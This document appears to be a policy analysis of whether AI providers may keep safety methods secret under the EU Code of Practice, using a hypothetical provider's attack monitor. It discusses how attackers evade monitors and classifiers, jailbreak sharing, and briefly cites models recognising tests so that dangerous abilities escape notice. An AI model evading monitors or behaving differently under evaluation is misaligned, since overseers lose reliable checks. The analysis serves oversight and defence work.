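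The industry acknowledges such motives. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' association, writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalties or legal liability.

Secrecy can greatly reduce how much a measure protects the public. Suppose F and three other providers raise their limits and sell equally capable models to the public without the monitor. On D's figures, before any safety margin, each of these models would contribute to one successful attack a year, and so would D's if it had no monitor. Running the monitor only at D would prevent 0.8 of these five attacks, while running it at all five companies would prevent four. The 0.8 may be too optimistic, since an attacker whom D blocks can try F's model instead.

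Providers have some incentives to disclose their safeguards. Good safety research attracts staff and customers, and a company that already runs a safeguard may be pleased if the regulator makes its competitors install one. Makers of pollution-control equipment have an especially strong incentive to publicise what their devices can do, because a stricter standard brings them customers. That incentive is weaker in AI, where the leading providers build many of their safeguards for their own use.

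Requiring every provider to use secret methods would remove the reward for keeping them secret, but it would put F in breach for not using something it cannot find out about. The AI Office could instead focus on results, much as EU pollution permits limit emissions without prescribing a particular technique. If the Office knows that D stops 80% of the remaining attacks, it can ask F what it has tried and why it stops fewer. It should not hold F to 80%, though, because if D's method were the only way to reach that figure, the requirement would in effect make the secret method the standard.

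### What providers tell the regulator and one another

The AI Office can learn of a secret method through the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, a signatory describes all the safety mitigations it has implemented, as well as new ones it intends to use for later versions and more advanced models. The Office must keep this information confidential, so F does not learn from the report how to build the monitor. But D apparently need not list a safeguard that it developed and then shelved, because that safeguard is neither in use nor planned. The Office might find it only by asking for D's records of key decisions.

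Two of the Code's recitals encourage providers to share methods more widely. In recital (e), signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and accept that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information about systemic risk. Under recital (f), more efficient alternatives to the usual methods deserve to be considered for "wider adoption", which is impossible if nobody else can learn them. But the recitals impose no separate duty to share, so D breaks no commitment by keeping its design from F. Eder and colleagues also propose that developers share new measures with the AI Office, but with the wider community of experts only "if appropriate".

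The companies have gone further through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. By May 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were taking part. The agreement covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards). Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards, monitoring and evaluations.

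The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used it to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing with nonmember companies, starting with other developers of advanced models.

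These exchanges seem to spread knowledge of attacks more than of defences. If D and F were both members, D might well warn F about a jailbreak that got past its monitor, but the agreement's categories do not include the monitor's design. Members may use shared information to improve their safeguards but do not have to share the safeguards themselves. The mention of safety protocols suggests that some members have shared them anyway. The Forum's director told the US Congress that the Forum also publishes safety and security practices on its website (Meserole, 2026). But neither the update nor the later brief identifies a safeguard that one company adopted from another, so there is little evidence that the agreement makes secret methods available.

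Forum membership is another limit. Mistral and xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter but are not among the Forum's six members. If all six knew how to build D's monitor and had promised to keep it among themselves, the monitor could still be unavailable to Mistral.

### Trade secrets and competition law

D may lawfully keep its monitor from competitors, but trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a method from everyone. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value for that reason, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can tell selected people in confidence without losing this protection, so D could license the monitor to F and still prevent F from passing it on. Similarly, under the 2024 product liability rules, a court may order a manufacturer to disclose a trade secret as evidence and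 can protect its confidentiality during and after the case.

Competition law will seldom force D to license the measure. EU courts have upheld orders to share intellectual property only in exceptional circumstances, broadly where competitors cannot do without it and a refusal would eliminate effective competition. F would struggle to show this if it could still sell its model to vetted firms, or if another kind of safeguard might work.

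Competition law also restricts what providers may agree to when they cooperate. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on technology they had that could reduce harmful diesel emissions below the legal limits. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the three manufacturers' technical cooperation, such as their joint development of software for dosing the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

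AI providers can presumably explain a monitor to one another on the same basis, provided they leave out things like prices and launch plans. But they could not lawfully agree to leave it off until a regulator requires it. Such an agreement would do more harm than D's silence, because no company would use the safeguard even though they all knew how to build it.

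## When publishing a safety method does harm

Provider D may have a better reason than profit to hide how its monitor works. Attackers who read the design might learn to avoid the monitor, which would then protect nobody. Eder and colleagues allow for this by accepting partial disclosure where sharing a method "raises security concerns or might undermine its effectiveness", two separate grounds that do not include commercial advantage.

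### Security, effectiveness and commerce

The security ground covers information that would help someone cause harm, even if the safety method would still work. For example, testing whether a model can help grow a dangerous virus requires an answer key from experts, which is itself a partial guide to growing the virus. Knowledge of a flaw can also be dangerous, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026.

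The effectiveness ground covers methods that work less well once people know about them, even if the information is harmless. For example, the questions in a programming test are of no use to a criminal, but if they get into a model's training data, the model may memorize the answers, and its score will then no longer measure its skill.

Some information falls under both grounds, such as the exact signs by which a monitor recognises an attacker. The distinction still matters because it affects who may see the information. D can usually describe a security flaw to another careful provider, but may have to withhold test questions because they could end up, by accident or on purpose, in the training data for that provider's next model. The damage also lasts for different lengths of time, since D can replace leaked test questions but nobody can take back instructions for growing a virus.

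Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Signatories may remove material to keep mitigations effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. D may therefore omit the monitor's design from its public summary simply because the design is commercially valuable. Under the memo's test, however, that reason would not excuse D from disclosing it.

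Measure 10.2 is narrower than the memo in another respect. It protects the effectiveness of "mitigations", and the Code's glossary definition of that term does not include evaluations, so it does not cover a test that publication would spoil. This should cause little trouble in practice, because the public summary of a Model Report needs only a high-level description of the results.

Peter Swire, an American law professor, has argued that security and competitive motives are largely independent. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarises his 2006 article, an organisation deciding what to reveal assesses the two separately. For example, the answer key to a virus test is dangerous to publish but has little market value, while a good way of filtering training data may be safe to publish and worth a great deal. When both motives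 favour secrecy, as they do for D's monitor, a company will naturally cite security, so regulators should examine that claim most closely in such cases.

### Secret keys and public designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed the requirements for a good military cipher. One was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. The key is a short piece of information, such as a number or a phrase, that sets up the cipher for particular messages. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army has to give its cipher system to many people, so the enemy will eventually capture a copy. Officers can change a key in minutes, but replacing the whole system may take years. Anderson notes in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that cryptographers still work this way.

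Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers can keep part of a system secret, but that part should be small and easy to replace.

Watermarking shows how this works for an AI safety measure. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets people check whether a model wrote a text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple version in 2023. Before each word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark about half of the vocabulary as favoured, and the model then picks favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can repeat the marking and count the favoured words. In a text of 200 words without a watermark, about 100 will be favoured by chance, give or take seven. If the count is 130, chance is a very poor explanation, because it would produce a count that high less than once in 50,000 texts.

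The watermark's design can be public because it can't be used to detect the watermark without the key. Google DeepMind published a more elaborate system, SynthID-Text, in 2024 together with its code. Another provider can adopt such a system and generate its own key, so the measure is fully available even though nobody shares a key. Outsiders can also study how well the watermark survives ordinary editing. If a key leaks, the provider can switch to a new one, although texts with the old watermark will be less reliable as evidence.

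Some safeguards, such as D's monitor, have no key in the strict sense. The closest equivalent is the monitor's list of warning signs and the scores at which it raises an alarm, which D can change more easily than the software around them.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Publishing a design helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to break it. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions these two effects are exactly equal.

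In Anderson's model, testers find the obvious flaws first, so new flaws turn up less often the longer they work. After *t* hours of testing, the chance of finding another in the next hour is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original work. If *K* is 1 and the testers have spent 10,000 hours, an attacker should expect to search for about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.

Suppose the owner hides the design, which makes every flaw take five times as long to find. If the testers had full access for their 10,000 hours, the attacker would need about 50,000 hours. But if the testers also worked without the design, their 10,000 hours achieved only as much as 2,000 hours with it. They left easier flaws behind, and the attacker, working at a fifth of the speed, would need 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 hours. Secrecy then gains the owner nothing, because the attacker would need the same time if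 the design were public.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls with some regret that some readers took this as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The model is more useful for identifying what makes them unequal. In the example, an AI provider can get the 50,000 hours by giving its own testers full access and everyone else none. Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly for ordinary software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon contribute far more than a few dozen employees. It would last longer for an AI safeguard that few outsiders test in good faith.

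The number of flaws matters as well. Anderson considers a system with a million flaws, each so rare that a tester would need a billion hours to find it. An attacker needs only one flaw, which they can expect to find in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours still has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the same flaw. AI models accept an almost unlimited variety of inputs, so their safeguards may well have a similarly large number of rare flaws. If so, publishing a safeguard so that volunteers can find its flaws one at a time would achieve little.

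### How much attackers learn from each attempt

Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains when each slogan is right by comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The table uses Swire's names and adds AI examples.

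| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a description of a filter everyone already uses | Open source: a method of filtering training data |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the warning signs in D's monitor | Information sharing: a newly discovered jailbreak |

Whether secrecy helps depends partly on how often attackers can try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a pit covered with leaves, with a sharp stake at the bottom. It may stop the first trespasser, but anyone who survives can tell others where it is, so the trap soon stops working. By contrast, a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. *Swire on Disclosure*, a 2004 post on Shostack + Friends Blog, identifies how much an attacker learns from each attack as the reason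 secrecy suits surveillance.

AI safeguards differ in how much they reveal to attackers. When a classifier blocks a dangerous request, the user sees the refusal at once, can easily try again and can discuss the result with strangers online. The way the classifier works will not stay secret for long, so a provider gives up less than it might think by publishing the general design. A monitor that quietly reviews accounts over several weeks reveals less, so keeping its methods secret remains useful unless the provider suspends accounts so predictably that attackers can work out why.

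Swire also suggests moving the pits. If the defender fills in some and digs others between attacks, old maps become useless and every attack is like a first attack. Changing a watermark key or the warning signs a monitor checks for has the same effect. This may explain why cryptographers and military planners disagree less than one would expect from their slogans.

Networked systems face many attacks from people who talk to one another, and Swire (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, thinks this strongly favours openness. However, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way, and finds that after full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of their potential targets and were more likely to begin early. An attacker can use a flaw directly, whereas the design of a safeguard is usually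 a step further from an attack. The finding is therefore a good reason to be careful with lists of a safeguard's known weaknesses, but a weaker reason to hide the safeguard itself.

### What is different about AI research

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models, which could produce plausible fake text. Other researchers published similar models in full, borrowing arguments from software security that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these arguments apply to AI. A software company can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically. Much misuse of AI instead exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software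 update can't stop employees from trusting a familiar voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. That conclusion concerns research that people can misuse, such as a better text generator, and it would be a mistake to apply it directly to safety methods, which are defensive from the start. Their list of factors is still useful. To judge how much attackers would gain, it asks:

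- whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers;
- whether they would notice, understand and be able to use it;
- whether knowledge of a defence can be turned into a better attack.

Defenders may also get the knowledge without publication, or fail to use it. How much publication helps them also depends on how many more people would work on the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread. A provider can repair the safeguards on a hosted model overnight, but if the model's weights are public, it cannot repair the copies on other people's computers. Similarly, in an example from Shevlane and Dafoe, nobody could quickly replace the world's master-key locks after a researcher published a weakness in them in 2003.

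People benefit most from a publication if they are skilled enough to use it but not to discover its contents themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Provider F, which could build D's monitor but has not worked out how, is in the middle of this zone. A lone attacker may be below it and an intelligence agency above it. If most attackers are outside the zone and most providers are inside, publication does more good than harm.

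Releasing a detector can help people evade it. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, also built a detector for them. After the detector had screened out the articles it identified as fake, the remaining ones were harder for it to catch until the team retrained it on new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as one reason not to make a detection system freely available. This reason applies more to finished detectors than to descriptions of how they work.

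### A simple test with numbers

Most of these considerations fit into one inequality. Publishing a method improves security if

*N*ᴅ × *U*ᴅ × *P* > *N*ᴀ × *U*ᴀ × *L*

The terms on the left describe defenders. *N*ᴅ is the chance that they would not otherwise have the knowledge, *U*ᴅ is the chance that they would use it, and *P* is the number of successful attacks a year that using it would prevent. On the right, *N*ᴀ and *U*ᴀ are the same chances for attackers, and *L* is the number of extra attacks that would succeed if they used the knowledge.

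Suppose D has developed a better way to filter dangerous text out of training data and also keeps a list of the warning signs its monitor looks for. D considers whether to publish the filtering method and whether to publish the list. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | *N*ᴅ | *U*ᴅ | *P* | Attacks prevented | *N*ᴀ | *U*ᴀ | *L* | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering method | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
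| Warning signs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

D should publish the filtering method. Other providers could use it on their next models, while attackers would gain little, because knowing how the filter worked would not help them recover what the model never learned. Even if *L* were ten times as large, publishing the method would still prevent more attacks than it added.

D should keep the warning signs to itself. They are suited to D's own customers, so other providers would benefit only a little from copying them. An attacker who knew them might undo the monitor's entire benefit at D, where it prevents 0.8 attacks a year. This conclusion is less certain than the one for the filter, because the estimated harm and benefit of publishing differ only by a factor of three and all six numbers are guesses.

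The answer can differ for another part of the same safeguard. Publishing the monitor's general design could prevent up to 3.2 attacks a year at the four other providers, and an attacker who learned only that such monitors exist would gain much less than one who had the list. The danger of publishing the list therefore hardly justifies hiding the design, as D does.

A common standard can also make a leak more harmful. If all five providers ran the monitor with the same list of warning signs, anyone who obtained the list could undermine all five monitors, which together prevent four attacks a year. A regulator that wants every provider to have a monitor should therefore prefer that each write its own list.

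The inequality leaves out some benefits of openness unrelated to security. Shevlane and Dafoe mention, for example, that publication lets outsiders hold laboratories to account. The inequality also treats the choice as all or nothing, although D could show the list to a few providers in confidence. D should not include the arrival of a rival's paper in *N*ᴀ. Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The AI Office has to ask this anyway, because its view of a method affects every provider.

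### Tests that leak into training data

The best evidence that publishing a safety method can make it less effective comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill built from 500 real bugs in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 and tracks progress on such tasks, among other things, under its policy for severe risks. It stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026.

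One reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the test in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. Each could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a name that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes.

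This didn't require anyone to cheat, because the projects are public and companies routinely train on public code. The effect on a score can be large. If a model can really solve 60% of the problems but has memorised the answers to 30% of them, it will score 30% + 0.6 × 70%, or 72%.

An inflated score on a test of dangerous skills makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is wasteful but cautious. The greater safety risk is an inflated score on a test of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Having read a test during training can also lower a model's score, because it gives the model one more way to recognise the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

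OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that developers can search for to remove a test from their training data. The Code's glossary also lists canary strings among the ways to show that an evaluation's results are accurate. Both precautions depend on the goodwill of whoever collects the data. A private test set gives stronger protection, and OpenAI now favours unpublished tests with specially written questions.

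A test can follow Kerckhoffs's principle if its authors publish the format, the scoring rules and some sample questions, and keep the other questions secret as the key. The public questions can also help detect contamination, since a model that scores 72% on them and 60% on equally hard private ones has probably been trained on the public ones. Whoever runs the model can usually record the private questions during testing, so the authors need either the provider's promise to delete them or a supply of new ones.

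Besides contamination, OpenAI complained that the test contained faulty problems, and secrecy would have made this worse. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults, such as checks that rejected correct repairs, in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI, whose page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10%. Many of the faults lasted a year and a half even though the test was public, and they might have lasted longer if it had been private.

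OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Test questions therefore need to be kept away from models but still read by someone other than their authors.

### When an embargo fails

Security researchers often report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and everyone involved keeps it secret until the fix is ready. Then the researchers publish. This embargo gives defenders a head start, provided nobody involved reveals the flaw early.

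Suppose researchers report a critical flaw in a programming language that a large share of websites use. The language's developers need three weeks to fix it, but word leaks after two. Attackers now know where to look and may find the flaw before the fix is ready. Cautious website owners may limit access to their sites until then, so the leak can do damage even if nobody attacks.

A secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. If each person has a 1% chance of letting it slip, a secret that ten people share has about a 10% chance of getting out, and one that 50 people share has about a 40% chance. These figures assume that people leak independently, which is only roughly true, but they show why a widely used product is hard to repair quietly.

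A safety method can be harder to keep secret than a software flaw. The developers of the programming language need to keep the flaw secret only until the fix is ready, and the details then matter less as websites install it. D's warning signs stay sensitive for as long as D uses them, so the risk of a leak grows over time. D should plan for a leak and have a replacement list ready.

### Whether secrecy protects weak safeguards

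A provider that is allowed to withhold details can also hide a safeguard that barely works. Machine-learning researchers usually publish their defences, often with the code, so that others can try to break them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all meant to protect classifiers from images designed to fool them. Its attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. The inventors had presumably tested their own work honestly and still missed the weaknesses. A company that had kept one of these defences secret would probably have gone on trusting it.

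Companies also have reasons not to look too closely at whether secrecy is justified. Anderson reports long experience with security vendors that kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only when forced to, for example by television publicity. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Swire expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society. The leading AI providers aren't monopolies, but each is the only source of information about its own safeguards.

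Outsiders can learn something about a safeguard without seeing its design. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its constitutional classifiers, and within a week four participants had got past all eight levels of the challenge. This produced useful evidence without Anthropic having to publish the classifiers. But people find flaws more slowly without the design, as in Anderson's model, so such a trial is an easier test for a safeguard than an attack by experts with full access.

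The objection is therefore a good one against hiding a whole safeguard, but much weaker against hiding its replaceable parts. A provider that withholds something should be able to name the part that has to stay secret and explain what it would do if that part leaked. D might answer that it could write and test a new list of warning signs in two weeks. If D said the monitor would be useless as soon as anyone understood it, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt the monitor. Covert surveillance deserves some allowance, because a hidden camera can work well for years even if it would be worthless once burglars knew where it was.

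## What partial disclosure must contain and who receives it

A provider with a good reason to keep part of a safety method secret still has to disclose the rest. Eder and colleagues accept partial disclosure as a way of satisfying the availability test, so the part that is disclosed must still make the method available. If Provider D announced only that it has a monitor, its rival F could not build anything from that partial disclosure.

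### What, from whom and for how long

Anyone making a partial disclosure must choose what to withhold, from whom, and for how long. A provider that watermarks its model's text withholds only the key, and withholds it from everyone until the key changes. For a few weeks, researchers who find a software flaw may tell only the people who can fix it. The answer key to a test about viruses may have to stay with a few vetted specialists indefinitely.

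Companies often claim secrecy for a whole method without saying what they are withholding, from whom, or for how long. A claim like "The monitor is confidential" is hard to dispute because it is so vague. D could instead say that it is withholding the monitor's warning signs from everyone except the AI Office and its evaluators until it replaces those signs. F might then accept that it can't see the signs and ask for the monitor's design.

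The choices also affect one another. A provider can usually reveal more to a small audience than to a large one. A short delay is easier to justify than a long one, and any delay should be judged against how long the models stay in use. If D withheld the entire design from every competitor for eighteen months, the models the design was meant to protect might have left the market by then.

### The minimum content

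Partial disclosure must at least give another competent provider enough information to adopt the measure or build an equivalent. It must also give an assessor, such as the AI Office or an outside evaluator, enough to judge the measure.

Patent law has a similar rule. The European Patent Convention requires an applicant to describe an invention clearly and completely enough for a person skilled in the field to carry it out. The applicant does not have to teach the basics of the field, and the skilled reader may have to do some routine experiments. An inventor can get up to twenty years of exclusive rights in return, while a provider that discloses a safeguard gets nothing comparable. But the standard suits safeguard disclosure well because it depends on what the reader can do afterwards rather than on the length of the document.

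EU pollution law offers a more detailed model. Under the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, the official conclusions on best available techniques describe each technique and include information for assessing where it applies, the emission levels it achieves and the monitoring that goes with it. An equivalent list for an AI safety measure might be:

1. The measure's function, including the harm it addresses.
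2. Its working principle: the main components, what each does and how the developers made them.
3. The conditions it needs, such as a hosted model, a certain stage of development, or particular data and staff.
4. Its results on a named model at a stated date, including failures and side effects.
5. A way for another provider to check that its own version works.
6. A statement of each item withheld, from whom, until when and on what ground.

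F needs the first five items to build the measure. An assessor can often manage with less detail about the working principle but needs the evidence behind the results. For example, an assessor can count how many attacks get past a classifier without knowing its training method, but F can't build a classifier from that count.

Sometimes a provider has a valid reason to withhold the working principle. F would then have to build an equivalent, so it would need a precise target and a good test of whether it had reached that target. These are enough only if a competent provider could use them to build an equivalent in a reasonable time.

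The memo's exception seems better read as excusing D from disclosing more than the minimum when it has a good reason for secrecy. A measure that nobody else can reproduce would still stay outside the common standard. The exception could also mean that a good reason lowers the minimum, so that even an unusable disclosure would pass, but that would hold F to a standard it cannot meet.

D can test a draft before submitting it by giving it to its own engineers who have never worked on the monitor and asking them to plan how they would build one. Their questions would show what the draft lacks.

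### What the Code sends to whom

Samwald and colleagues spread the Code's disclosure rules over several measures, each with its own recipient and its own limits on secrecy.

| Provision | Recipient | What they receive | What the provider may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.4 | AI Office | The Framework, within five business days of confirmation | Nothing |
| Measure 7.7 | AI Office | The Model Report, by the time the model goes on the market | Only what national security law requires it to remove |
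| Measure 10.1 | AI Office, on request | Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations | The measure mentions no removals |
| Measure 3.5 | Independent external evaluators | Free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards | Access for a given risk, if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe |
| Measure 10.2 | The public | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Details that would weaken mitigations, and sensitive commercial information |

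The exception in Measure 7.7 is narrow. For example, an American provider might have to remove results from a test that used classified data, but it could not remove a design just because a competitor would find it useful. The AI Office may let a provider deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the provider seems to be acting in good faith. Even then, the provider must promptly send an interim version explaining why it considers the risk acceptable.

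A report can lack detail even if redactions are banned. Measure 7.3 requires a description of every safety mitigation and its limitations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It doesn't specify how long the description must be, so a provider could describe a complicated classifier in two sentences without redacting anything. The Office would then have to request the detailed description that Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

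Giving external evaluators a model to test doesn't by itself give them the design of its safeguards. For tests before release, Appendix 3.4 also calls for them to receive information such as test sets and relevant training data, as appropriate. Evaluators who test a model after release may publish what they find. The Code protects them from retaliation only if they follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk.

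The six-week limit applies only to findings by outsiders. A provider that removes its own method from a public summary has no deadline for restoring it. Measure 10.2 also doesn't require the provider to mark removals, so a reader can't tell a brief summary from one with important parts missing.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Under recital (d) of the Code, the AI Office handles information from signatories in line with Article 78 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the article is meant to let EU and national authorities cooperate in trust. Everyone who applies the Act should protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, as well as public security and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

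Article 78 therefore protects both D's commercial secrets and a list of ways to make a weapon. Unlike the memo, it doesn't separate commercial from security reasons, because it mainly governs what an authority does with information it already has. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) call this confidentiality "reactive". It restricts further circulation of information but doesn't release a provider from a duty to disclose it. So D can't refuse to describe its monitor to the AI Office on the ground that the design is a trade secret.

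Article 78's protection does not cover trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include disclosure to protect a legitimate interest that the law recognises. Margoni and King apply this exception to the public summary of training data that every provider owes, which copyright holders need in order to enforce their rights. F has a weaker claim to D's design, because it has a duty of its own to meet but no right against D that the design would help it enforce. The AI Office would take a considerable legal risk by relying on the exception to send F the design.

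Article 78 also applies to outside experts who work for the regulator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), in force since August, requires experts who evaluate a model for the Commission to commit to confidentiality and maintain proper information security. The Commission can demand all the access that the provider's employees have, including access to source code and model weights. An assessor with this access should rarely lack the information needed to judge a measure.

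### The recipient who is missing

Other providers get much less information. Margoni and King sort the Act's disclosure duties for general-purpose models into three tiers, for regulators, companies that build on the model, and the public. Competitors have no separate tier. Under the Code, only the AI Office receives D's design, and F can read only the public summary.

One procedure can give a competitor's advisers detailed information about the design. Suppose the European Commission plans to fine F for inadequate safeguards, and its preliminary findings cite documents about D's monitor. F has a right to see the evidence against it. Under the Commission's 2026 regulation, F itself receives a version without D's business secrets. The full documents normally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. F may pay these advisers, but they must not be its employees. They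 could learn exactly how the monitor works, but they may use what they read only for the case, so they can't pass it on to F or help F build a monitor.

That arrangement is sensible for a fair hearing, in which F needs to defend itself, but it does not make the monitor available to the people who would have to build it, because they never see the design.

The AI Office could publish general guidance instead. If it wrote that some providers review accounts over several weeks and that this stops many attacks, F would at least know which approach to try. But Article 78 would limit how specific the guidance could be, and D would have little reason to agree to more detail.

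### A register with tiers

The memo's secure submission channels and its register of state-of-the-art measures would together fill this gap. Eder and colleagues propose tiered access to the register's sensitive details. The Signatory Taskforce can already tell providers what counts as state of the art, but a register would also inform researchers and others outside the companies.

Three tiers of disclosure would probably be enough. Anyone could read the first, which would contain a measure's function, conditions and overall results, along with the statement of what is missing. Providers subject to the state-of-the-art duty could apply to read the second, which would explain the principle the measure works on and the method for checking it. The third would be for the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and appointed evaluators, and would contain the supporting evidence and the most sensitive details.

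D would submit its monitor through the secure channel and propose a tier, a ground for secrecy and an end date for each part. The AI Office would assess the monitor against the memo's three tests. If it recognised the measure, it would publish the first-tier entry, and F could then apply to read the second tier. F would name the engineers who needed access, and they would sign terms limiting them to safety work. These engineers would have to be F's employees because they would be building the monitor. D would therefore have to trust F more than the fining procedure requires, and F's engineers would still know what they had read when they moved to other projects.

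Because of Article 78, the second tier would normally depend on D's consent, which D could give in the submission form. The 2026 regulation has a similar rule for fining proceedings, where anyone who voluntarily supplies a document agrees that the Commission may grant access to it under the regulation's safeguards.

D could still avoid all this by submitting nothing. The register would offer a safe way to share for those who already want to, such as university teams, vendors and companies that want their competitors to carry the same burden. It would also reach signatories outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as Mistral. It would do little to get a company to share if that company profits from being the only one with a safeguard.

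### Redaction rules in other laws

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

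The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost exactly the same redaction rule as California's law. It also requires the largest developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

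Both states are more lenient than the memo because they accept trade secrets as a ground for redaction, but they are stricter than the Code about marking what has been removed. Neither state requires developers to routinely send it an unredacted framework. The confidential material that state agencies receive is mainly incident reports and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. Californians can therefore see that a passage is missing, but there may be no official who has read it. In the EU, the regulator has the whole Framework, but the public can't see where the summary has gaps. A provider that sells in both places could, with little extra work, give the AI Office the full text and publish one marked version for everyone else.

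Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, which covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, a public authority decides what operators may remove from their safety reports. Operators of the most hazardous sites write these reports, and members of the public can request them. An operator may ask the authority to withhold parts of a report for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality. If the authority agrees, the operator supplies an amended report without those parts. The amended report must still cover the general accident hazards and their possible effects on people and the environment. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, by contrast, the provider itself decides what to remove.

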